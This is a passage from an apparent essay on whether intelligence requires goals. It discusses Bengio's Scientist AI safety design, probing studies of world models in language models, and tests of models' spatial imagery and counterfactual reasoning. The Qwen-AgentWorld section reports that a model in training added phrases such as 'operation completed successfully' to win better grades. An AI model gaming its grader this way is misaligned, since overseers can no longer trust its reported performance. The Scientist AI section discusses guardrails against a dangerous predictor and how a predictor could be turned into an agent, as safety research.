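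By this standard, a language model isn't goal-directed after its initial training, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning usually make it goal-directed. The models that win olympiad medals have had that later training, so they are good evidence that a machine can be intelligent while serving other people's goals, but they do little to show that intelligence needs no goals at all.

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data and weights them by probability. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It keeps no memory between questions, and it cannot choose a convenient answer, because only one probability is correct given the theories and the data.

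Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work this out in more detail. Suppose fish are dying in a lake and somebody asks whether pesticide is the cause. The data include a newspaper report in which a local farmer says he hasn't sprayed his fields. A language model trained to continue such reports learns to write farmers' denials. Scientist AI would instead record as a fact that the farmer said this, and treat whether he sprayed as a separate question. The researchers call this contextualization.

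Next, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the answer, such as "the farmer sprayed his fields". The Predictor, a neural network, estimates how likely they are. Suppose it estimates a 0.3 probability that he sprayed. It also estimates a 0.6 probability that pesticide killed the fish if he sprayed, and 0.1 if he didn't, since pesticide could have come from somewhere else. The overall probability that pesticide killed the fish is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The system can also show the statements it used so a person can check them.

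Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people hear its answers. For example, election forecasts can sway voters, so if developers kept whichever version of a forecaster had turned out to be right, they might select one whose forecasts caused the predicted result. The Predictor instead learns only from a fixed collection of data. It can still predict how its own forecast would affect an election, but nothing in its training favours one winner over another.

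In *AI Safety* (2026), separate code called the scaffold receives the assigned goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much each action or answer would add to the risk of harm, and blocks it if the added risk is too high. The complete system can therefore be an agent that pursues the goals it is assigned, and only the Predictor is supposed to be intelligent without having goals. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could also make an agent by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do next and then doing it.

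### What LawZero has reported

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build this system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The 2026 paper is its most substantial result so far. It proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how badly they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

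These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise by accident. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are reasonable, but the theorem assumes their conclusions rather than proving them. The paper also lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. This gap is large because the system's honesty depends on telling facts and claims apart across an enormous amount of text.

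The limit concerns the Predictor's danger, not its ability, so a Predictor that always declined to answer would be perfectly safe. A useful Predictor also has to generalise from a few verified facts to subjects where the data contain almost only people's claims. The researchers present the idea that it can do this as an assumption to test.

LawZero's *Research* page also describes an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment did not test the Scientist AI design. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero has published a design, a safety argument and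 some related research, but has not reported a complete Scientist AI to compare with a leading language model.

### Choosing the next experiment

A scientist also has to decide what to look at. A biologist who arrives at the lake could test the water, dissect a fish or count the reeds. She has to rank what matters, and the ranking seems to come from what she wants, such as saving the remaining fish. Jaeger's argument about the engine block is a general version of this objection. If it is right, a system without desires could answer questions about data that others had collected but could never conduct an inquiry.

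Statisticians have a way to rank experiments that doesn't mention wanting. They measure uncertainty in bits, using the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where each pᵢ is the probability of one possible explanation. H is zero when one explanation is certain, and it is largest when all of them are equally likely. The expected information gain of an experiment is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

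Suppose the fish deaths have four possible causes (pesticide, lack of oxygen, a parasite and a virus), each with a probability of 0.25, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Two fully reliable tests are available, but there is only enough money for one.

- A chemical test shows whether pesticide was the cause. There is a 25% chance that it was, which would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise three equally likely causes remain, and the uncertainty is 1.585 bits. The average is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits.
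- Dissecting a dead fish shows whether an infection killed it. Either result leaves two equally likely causes, or 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1 bit.

The dissection is the better choice. Now suppose a receipt proves that the farmer did spray. The probability of pesticide rises to 0.6, and the other three causes share the remaining 0.4 equally. The expected gain is now 0.97 bits from the chemical test and 0.84 from the dissection, so the chemical test comes first. The new evidence changed the ranking without any change in what anybody wanted.

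Bengio and colleagues rely on the same general idea when they claim that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments, without needing agents trained by reinforcement learning. The idea can also be used to answer Jaeger. An engine block's hardness is relevant to opening a coconut, and its colour isn't, because only the hardness changes the probability that the shell will break, which a system could learn without being hungry.

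However, the calculation starts only after somebody has asked what killed the fish. A machine told to learn as much as possible about everything might well start by measuring every blade of grass on the shore, because nobody knows their exact lengths and measuring them all would yield far more bits than either test. The formula also treats the four causes as equally important. If a town drinks from the lake, its residents will want the chemical test first, even when the dissection has the higher expected gain, because pesticide could poison them and a fish virus probably couldn't. And if one test costs ten times as much as the other, somebody has to decide how much a bit is worth.

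Information gain can therefore replace desire in deciding how to investigate a question, but not in deciding which question to investigate or how much a mistake would matter. A user can decide both, which is enough for an intelligent servant. But this doesn't show that a system could carry out an inquiry with no goals at all, because a machine that picks the most informative test and runs it is disposed to reduce its own uncertainty, and that is a desire in the weakest sense. In Bengio's design, the Predictor doesn't have this desire because it only estimates what each test would show, and a person or the scaffold chooses which test to run.

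### Critics of the *Nature* comment

Most of the published replies deny that language models are intelligent and don't address the point about autonomy. Vannacci's (2026) letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. He argues that engineers know a language model works by predicting tokens, and that this explains its behaviour without appeal to intelligence. He would be convinced only by behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully account for. But no machine could pass that test, since a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail the test too, unless he exempted them by definition.

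The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of this point on Daily Nous. A shopper can usually recognise an apple at a glance, but not after learning that people have been making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine built to produce them. That is a sound reason to look inside the models, but it doesn't show what is there, and it has no bearing on whether an intelligent system needs goals.

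The philosopher Edward Feser argues in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the comment's definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that require intelligence. He thinks computers can only simulate intelligence, much as stage magicians simulate magic. He defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. That definition doesn't mention wanting, so it gives no reason to reject the comment's claim about autonomy, even though Feser rejects its conclusion about language models. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) rejects the question itself, describing human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that the answer is partly yes and partly no.

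In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) mainly objects that engineers design language models to produce the signs that people take as evidence of thought, so those signs prove little. But he also suggests that intelligence might involve an "impulse to produce and resolve doubt". The fish example has doubt, measured in bits, and a way to resolve it. It lacks the impulse if that means more than a rule for picking the next test, but Salvaggio doesn't explain what the impulse would add to the investigation.

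Only Will Conner, in another reply on Daily Nous, attacks the claim about autonomy directly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them, and he complains that the paper denies this without argument. The complaint is fair, but Conner also says that this requirement would put general intelligence beyond language models in principle, which doesn't follow. The butler forms a new goal when he can't get sole, and a coding agent forms one when it decides to install a missing program it needs. Conner's requirement excludes such systems only if the new goals must not serve anyone else's goals. A woman who retires and decides to learn the cello has a goal like that, but it doesn't obviously make her better than the butler at solving unfamiliar problems.

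## Whether language models contain a model of the world

Maudlin's fake fruit is a reason to look inside a language model as well as at its answers, and researchers who have looked inside have mostly searched for a world model. Suppose that in a story, Anna moves her keys from a drawer to her coat and then needs them. A language model will predict that she reaches into her coat. It may be keeping track of the keys, or it may have learned that the place mentioned last is usually the right one. This shortcut fails if the story instead reads "Anna moved the keys to her coat after taking her gloves out of the drawer," because the drawer is now mentioned last.

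If predicting text well requires a model of what the text is about, researchers should be able to find that model inside the network, and altering it should change what the network writes. If the network relies on shortcuts, it should do well in familiar situations and fail when the situation changes. Both predictions could be partly right, since a network could model some things and use shortcuts for others. Zidan and colleagues are sceptical, writing that LLMs generally have no persistent representation of the state of the world and are weak at causal reasoning and long-term planning.

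### Reading a board out of a network

The classic experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used a network that is tiny by current standards. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained it on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only lists of the squares where players had moved, with no information about the colours, the rules or even the existence of a board.

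After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes its input. They ran games through the network, recorded the activations after each move, and paired them with the true board at that point. They trained the probe on 80% of these pairs to classify a square as empty, black or white, and tested it on the rest. At the best layer, the probe was wrong only 1.7% of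 the time.

A probe could also succeed by computing the state of the board from traces of the moves. To check this, Li and colleagues probed an untrained network, whose activations also contain such traces. The probe's error rate on that network never fell below 25%, so its own computation couldn't explain most of its success on the trained one.

They also tried a simpler, linear probe, which can only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add up the results. It was wrong at least 20% of the time, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works well on the same network if it reports whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing,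 because the researchers may have been looking for it in the wrong form.

### Changing the board

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its calculation and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers tended to restore the original disc. Then they let the network finish and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

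If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, the researchers took the network's top ten predictions and counted every illegal move on the list and every legal move missing from it. The network averaged 0.12 errors. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards, so the intervention had changed its predictions to match the new legal moves almost exactly. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, which the network can't have seen in training, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. These results are strong evidence that the network calculated legal moves from its representation of the board.

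The network also had to represent what each move does, since it couldn't have kept track of the colours without flipping the trapped discs. It therefore had a world model, though of a very small world with no hidden information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy, so the original result wasn't limited to one network.

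### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to ordinary English. They gave a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes could identify the relation from the activations almost perfectly.

The relations also had something like the geometry of real space. The average activations for a relation are a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. When the researchers reduced this space to three dimensions, the arrows for "left" and "right" pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. When they reduced it to two, the sum of the arrows for "above" and "left" pointed about 1° away from the arrow for "diagonally above and left". That difference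 was 23° in three dimensions and more than 65° in the full space, so the geometry describes only part of what the network represents.

Tehenan and colleagues added one of these arrows to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 62% of the time for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is harder to isolate because it spans several tokens.

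This is weaker evidence than the Othello intervention. Changing the colour of a disc changed which moves the network treated as legal, a consequence the network had to compute. Adding the arrow for "left" made the model output "left", which could also happen if the arrow simply made that word more likely. The evidence would be stronger if moving the cup changed the model's answer about what a falling spoon would hit. The experiment also covered only stationary objects, so it can't show whether the model represents how a scene changes.

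### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) set up a case in which the usual tests give a misleadingly good result. They trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections.

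By three measures, one network trained only on the shortest taxi routes had learned the map. It found the shortest route between new pairs of starting point and destination 97% of the time, almost all its turns were legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

The researchers then added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with randomly chosen legal turns from which the taxi could still reach its destination. Without detours, 99% of the network's routes were valid. This fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of the turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. Somebody who knew Manhattan would find another way from the new corner.

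To see what was wrong with the network's map, Vafa and colleagues tested whether it recognised when two routes led to the same place. Suppose one taxi goes north then east, another goes east then north, and both reach the same corner. If they have the same destination, they can continue in exactly the same ways. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each turn in it a probability above 1%. A network that accepts "north, north, west" after one route but not after the other is treating one corner as two places. The shortest-route network accepted the same continuations for only 10% of the pairs of routes that led to the same place.

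It also confused different places. If two taxis are in different states, at least one continuation is legal for one taxi and illegal for the other, and the network identified only 20% of these continuations.

Checking one turn at a time misses such errors because many corners allow the same next turn. Vafa and colleagues describe a game with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

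A network trained on random journeys did better. It accepted the same continuations for half of the pairs of routes that led to the same place, and 97% of its routes were valid even when the researchers replaced half of its turns. It was larger than the shortest-route network and had far more data, but size can't be the whole explanation. An equally large network was trained on routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and only 52% of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns. Random journeys include streets that an efficient driver would never use but that a network needs after a detour.

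The two original Othello networks differed in the same way. The one trained on random games passed the board version of the same-place test and coped with imposed moves, while the one trained on championship games failed at both.

However, even the network trained on random journeys had an incoherent map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from its routes, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. So a network can handle many detours without having a coherent map, and the map alone doesn't determine how well it will perform.

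The researchers also tested language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. The best model on this measure, a version of Qwen 1.5, did so 53% of the time. All these models are more than two years old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

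### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planets' orbits discovers the force behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits in the 17th century because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

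where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

The network learned from 10 million sequences of positions in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it a little more on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If the network already represented masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough for it to generalise correctly.

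They gave the model the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. Next they trained it on the forces in a larger set of solar systems, and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When a comparison model was given direct access to the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

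The method's result on Othello seems to contradict Li and colleagues. A transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, was no better at treating identical boards alike when learning a new task if it had first been trained on Othello games. It scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for an untrained transformer. Networks of another type, when trained further to reconstruct the board, often got discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks tend to represent just enough of the board to predict the next move. This is compatible with the earlier intervention, which showed that the board representation controls move predictions, because a network can use a representation for the task it was originally trained on without using it for other tasks.

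The orbit result shows that very accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of causes. But the network didn't need Newton's law to predict the orbits in its data, because the simulated planets didn't affect each other and Kepler's ellipses were enough. The data also didn't include actions, such as pushing a planet off course, where the law would have helped it predict the results. The failure therefore counts more against the hope that a network will discover the laws of physics from observation than against the claim that a language model can learn the results of common actions.

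The researchers' setup may also have caused some of the failure. The network received positions as tokens, with 7,000 possible values for each coordinate, so it had to learn which values were close together. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that transformers can learn the Newtonian model if engineers build in a few general assumptions, such as that space is smooth and that the recent past matters most. Engineers still have to supply these assumptions, though they contain little about gravity itself.

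### Predicting the result of an action

Sutton claims that language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. Researchers can test this directly by describing a situation and an action to a language model, asking it what happens next, and comparing its answer with what really happened. A model used this way is called a language world model. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines it as one that predicts the next observation from a description of the environment, the history so far and the proposed action.

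*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports such a test by the Qwen team. The team recorded AI agents working in seven kinds of software environment, including the command line, web browsers and Android phones. At 2,170 points in these recordings, a language model had to predict how the environment would respond to the agent's action. For example, it might have to predict that a program will run out of memory, or which screen will appear when the agent taps "Buy Now". Another model, GPT-5.2, compared each prediction with the real response and graded it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The table gives the scores out of 100 for four of the environments and the average for all seven. The last column gives the scores for a version of Qwen that the team trained specifically to predict responses.

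| Environment | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to external tools | 70.10 | 54.93 | 68.24 |
| Software engineering | 66.29 | 64.10 | 68.49 |
| Command line | 53.69 | 59.18 | 57.73 |
| Web search | 37.26 | 35.14 | 37.82 |
| Average of all seven | 58.25 | 56.59 | 58.71 |

These scores can give a prediction credit for looking like real command-line output even if it contains the wrong result, so they aren't percentages of correct predictions. The models did best on format and consistency and worst on factual accuracy. This gives Sutton some support, because we would expect it from a system that is better at imitating a response than at working out what the response will be. But the models couldn't have got many of these points by predicting what a person would say. To predict that a program will run out of memory, for example, a model has to work out how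 much memory the program needs.

Some mistakes also come from missing information. Nobody can predict the contents of a file they have never seen. The Qwen team allowed for this by requiring an exact match only where the history determines the answer, as with the result of a calculation, and accepting any plausible value for things like the time. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for one prompt, so the model never sees the detail that decides the outcome. A model can also predict an output correctly and still lose track of the environment. If a command deletes a file and prints nothing, the model may correctly predict the empty response but later behave as if the file were still there.

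Sutton also objected that a language model isn't surprised by what happens, meaning that nothing in it changes when its prediction is wrong. Qwen-AgentWorld's training meets this objection, but only while the training lasts. The model learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions of other agents, rather than its own, and its weights changed according to how its predictions differed from the real responses. This raised the average score of the larger version from 54.74 to 58.71 and that of a smaller one from 47.73 to 56.39.

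In a separate experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict only command-line responses. Its scores also rose for web search, from 20.2 to 32.0, and for software engineering, from 52.0 to 63.5. This looks like the transfer between situations that Sutton says he doesn't see, but some of the gain may come from the model learning what the grader rewards. During training, the team found a model adding remarks such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions to get better grades, and changed the grading to stop this.

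*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also trains language models to predict the results of their actions. In its examples, the trained model describes what will happen in a simulated household but leaves out incidental details such as objects' ID numbers. In a customer-service simulation, it considers several replies a user might give before predicting one. LeCun wants world models to predict abstract descriptions and to allow for several futures, and these examples suggest that a language model can learn to do both in text.

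Researchers can also use such predictions to judge an agent's actions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent in training proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each one, and the system estimates the chance of success from there. This resembles LeCun's Mode 2, but the world model predicts only one step ahead, and the agent carries out its first proposal whatever the estimates are.

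### From small networks to large ones

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned from a single kind of sequence, so they can't show how good a world model GPT-5.4 has. But the Othello network shows that learning to predict the next token can produce more than a list of surface correlations, and the taxi and orbit networks show that a system can predict well without a coherent model of what lies behind the data.

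The taxi study also gives a reason to expect better world models in large language models, because their training text is far more varied than a collection of shortest routes. But people often write down the solution that worked and leave out their mistakes, which makes some of that text similar to the shortest routes. Reinforcement learning may help, since a model that practises programming makes many mistakes and has to recover from them. Researchers can't easily check any of this as they did with Othello, where they knew the colour of every disc. For most of what a large language model writes about, nobody has a complete list of the possible states to compare with its activations.

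Whether a language model has a world model is therefore a matter of degree, a bit like whether somebody knows Manhattan. The shortest-route network's model of Manhattan was accurate enough for giving directions but not for coping with a closed road. GPT-5.4 scored almost twice as high for tool calls as for web search. The theorem about general agents also implies degrees of accuracy, since agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models.

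LeCun's doubts are mainly about the physical world, where there is the least evidence that language models contain a world model. All seven of the Qwen team's environments are software, which a language model can read and act on entirely through text. A model that correctly predicts the output of a command might still fail to predict that pushing a cup quickly will spill the coffee.

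## Whether language models can imagine

Imagery, simulation and invention are separate abilities. A language model might plan well in text but be unable to mentally rotate a shape, or it might do both but never produce an idea that wasn't in its training data.

### Pictures and descriptions

Psychologists argued for decades about what a mental image is. Stephen Kosslyn thought it resembles a picture, with a layout that a person can inspect as if it were in front of them. Zenon Pylyshyn thought it is a description, made of statements like "the handle is on the left of the cup", and that the impression of looking at a picture plays no part in the thinking.

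In the best-known experiment, from 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people drawings of two block figures at different angles and asked whether they showed the same object. The time people took increased linearly with the difference in angle, as if they were turning one figure in their minds until it matched the other. Pylyshyn generally explained such timings by saying that people know how real objects move and imitate that movement, whatever form their thoughts take.

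Most researchers eventually sided with Kosslyn, but aphantasia, the lack of mental images that between 1% and 4% of people report, has reopened the question. These people do almost as well as everyone else on imagery tasks, which suggests that the tasks don't require a picture in the mind, and they tend to say that they use words. But they may have images they aren't conscious of, since people are often wrong about how they do things. Or imagery may be two abilities, one for what things look like and one for where things are and how they move. Some patients with brain damage have lost their conscious images but can still reason about space.

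Language models bear on this dispute because a model that receives only text would seem to have only descriptions to work with.

### An umbrella made from letters

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave people and language models a task that psychologists had thought impossible without mental pictures. Finke, Pinker and Farah devised it in 1989. In one item, the subject imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, attaches a capital J to the bottom centre, and says what the result looks like (an umbrella).

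Describing the letters in words can also lead to the answer. A D has a straight edge on its left and a bulge on its right. A quarter turn to the left moves the right side to the top, so the bulge is now on top and the straight edge is underneath. A J is a stick with a hook at its lower end. Together they form a dome with a hooked stick hanging from the middle of its flat side, which is an umbrella.

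McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original items, with clearer wording, and wrote 48 new ones so that models couldn't rely on memorized answers. In one new item, an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D form a computer mouse. A hundred people each listened to 15 items and answered without drawing anything. Because many of the shapes have several reasonable names, 376 other people rated how well each answer fitted a picture of the intended shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The researchers averaged these ratings with their own because the raters kept giving high marks to literal answers such as "bd".

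People averaged 2.85. GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65, and both differences are too large to attribute to chance. McCarty and Morales also claim that OpenAI's o3 beat people, with an average of 3.13, but its p-value of .0067 is above their own threshold of .0028. They set that threshold by dividing the usual .05 by 18, because they made 18 comparisons, and with that many, chance alone would more likely than not produce at least one p-value below .05. A more expensive version, o3-Pro, averaged 3.31 and did meet the threshold.

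GPT-5 scored much higher when it reasoned more in writing, averaging 3.35 at its highest reasoning setting, 2.97 at medium, 2.53 at low and 2.04 at minimal, as one would expect if the model puts the shape together step by step in words, as in the description of the umbrella.

When o3 had to generate an image at each step and use it, its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77, and two weaker models did about as well with images as without. This is only weak evidence that pictures don't help, because image generators are bad at combining parts exactly as instructed, so poor drawings may have misled o3. The open models all did badly, and the researchers don't know why. The weakest, Alibaba's Qwen 3, averaged 1.58.

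The experiment is good evidence that a system can combine shapes from verbal instructions and recognise the result, but weaker evidence about how it does so. The leading models had probably seen many images in training, and outsiders don't know enough about their design to rule out something picture-like inside them. McCarty and Morales think the models more likely relied on descriptions, perhaps with some help from what they learned from images.

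### Turning a stack of cubes

*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) reports much worse results on a task like Shepard and Metzler's. The model sees a picture of a small stack of cubes and three others, and has to pick the one that doesn't show the same stack from another angle. GPT-5.2 got 20 of 40 problems right (50%), while guessing would get about 13 right. In an earlier study of the same task, people scored about 79%.

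The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a tool for rotating the stacks in three dimensions. The model could, for example, turn a stack 30 degrees to the left and use the new picture to choose its next step. Over ten runs it scored between 50% and 62.5%. In its best run, it solved only five more problems than it had without the tool. When the researchers encouraged it to turn each stack all the way around and look for a matching picture, it scored 52.5%.

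GPT-5.2 did much better when the researchers added a reset command that returned every stack to a standard position, in which two identical stacks produce identical pictures. It then scored between 85% and 97.5%, depending on the prompt. It could therefore understand the question and compare flat images, but it had difficulty with images of the same object from different angles.

Simpler tests gave similar results. Hayashi and Hirata showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of an object, before and after a 15-degree turn, and asked which way it had turned. The model got one of six directions right. When the object turned down, the model answered "up" because the top was visible. Four image generators, asked to draw an object after a 30-degree turn, all returned the original picture.

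Hayashi and Hirata compare this to aphantasia, but stress that they mean it as a metaphor. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because a person without mental images could still solve the problems with the tool, which does the turning so that the person only has to look. GPT-5.2 failed even with the tool, which suggests that its main problem is seeing, not imagining. The transformer design doesn't explain the failure either. VGGT, a transformer trained specifically to work out camera positions, found the right rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of pictures, compared with 14 for GPT-5.2 with the tool.

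The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ. The task of making an umbrella from letters is given in words, uses shapes that people have often described, and involves simple moves such as quarter turns and mirror images. The stack of cubes is shown in a picture, has no name, and can be turned by any angle. A model may be good at transforming a shape from an accurate description but bad at getting that description from a picture.

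A fair test of this explanation would give the model the same stacks as text, with three coordinates for each cube. A quarter turn around the vertical axis changes (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z), so a cube at (2, 1, 0) moves to (−1, 2, 0). If GPT-5.2 solved the problems in that form, its weakness would be in vision. The study also used only 40 problems and dates from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

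### Whether anybody sees the umbrella

The scores don't show whether language models experience images, because the human participants' performance had no significant correlation with how vivid their mental images were. In McCarty and Morales's study, each person also filled in a standard questionnaire on the vividness of their imagery. One of the hundred got the lowest possible questionnaire score, meaning no imagery at all, but came fifth in the letter task. Of the seven people who reported extremely vivid images, four finished 77th or lower.

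So a person can do very well at the task without reporting any images, and badly while reporting vivid ones. If performance is such a poor guide to experience in people, who can at least report what they experience, then neither GPT-5's score of 3.35 nor GPT-5.2's trouble with cubes can show whether these models see anything.

Whether a model forms mental pictures matters less for general intelligence than it might seem. If intelligence is what a system can do, then naming the umbrella counts whether or not the model pictured anything. The same is true of working out what would have happened or inventing a theory, neither of which obviously requires a picture.

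### What would have happened otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question about causes. One kind is whether a falling barometer means a storm is coming, and another is what would happen if somebody tampered with the barometer. The third kind, the counterfactual, is about how a past event would have gone under different conditions, such as whether a ship would have survived yesterday's storm if it had stayed in port.

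A counterfactual is harder than an ordinary prediction because the answer depends on past circumstances, some of which nobody observed. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the reasoner has to reconstruct the hidden circumstances from what happened, keep them fixed, change one decision, and work out the new result. If the circumstances also changed, the result would not show the effect of the decision alone.

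Suppose a woman rows due north for an hour. She expects from experience to end up 5 km north of where she started, but a current also carries her 2 km east. If she had rowed south instead, she would have ended up 5 km south and 2 km east, because the same current would have been flowing. A model of rowing that ignores the current would wrongly put her 5 km due south.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) contains a proof that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't answer such questions on its own, however much data it has. No record contains the same hour twice, with the same current and a different heading. But the paper also gives a simple correction, which works when the action and the disturbance push separately:

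counterfactual result ≈ observed result + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the real action).

For the rower, the two predictions are 5 km south and 5 km north, so the second has to be moved 10 km south to reach the first. She really ended up 5 km north and 2 km east, and moving that point 10 km south gives 5 km south and 2 km east. In four simulated environments, this correction raised the accuracy of JEPA models, the kind LeCun favours, from an R² of 38–46% to 86–96%. So an agent that can simulate its next action, as LeCun's planner and Dreamer 4 do, still needs an extra step to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

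*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models take that step, using short computer programs with a hidden number. In one example, the hidden number r is a whole number between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. What would it have returned if x had been 10? Since 23 is not a multiple of 20, the program must have added, so r is 3. The answer is 3 − 10 = −7.

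Models did well when the researchers revealed the hidden number, which made the task an ordinary question about running a program. The accuracy of leading models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped by 25–40% when they had to infer the number first. Their usual mistake was not using the original result to work it out.

Vashishtha and colleagues reduced the problem by training small Qwen models in two ways. Copying a stronger model's worked solutions helped with programs like those in the training set but made the models worse at other kinds. Reinforcement learning helped with new kinds of program and with word problems. This supports Sutton's preference for trial and error over imitation, though the trial and error started from a language model.

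Those models are now old, but a much newer one has trouble with a related task. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra problems in retrograde chess, where the solver works backwards to find which moves could have led to a position. Astra failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts, and in 18 of 24 when it could write and run code. It rejected legal histories and treated pieces that were only temporarily in the way as if they had always been there. Pricope suspects that the web contains too few worked explanations of such puzzles. The test had only 12 puzzles, which many good chess players would find hard, so it is better evidence of an unexpected gap in a model that can do research mathematics than of a general inability to reason about the past.

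### Worlds with different rules

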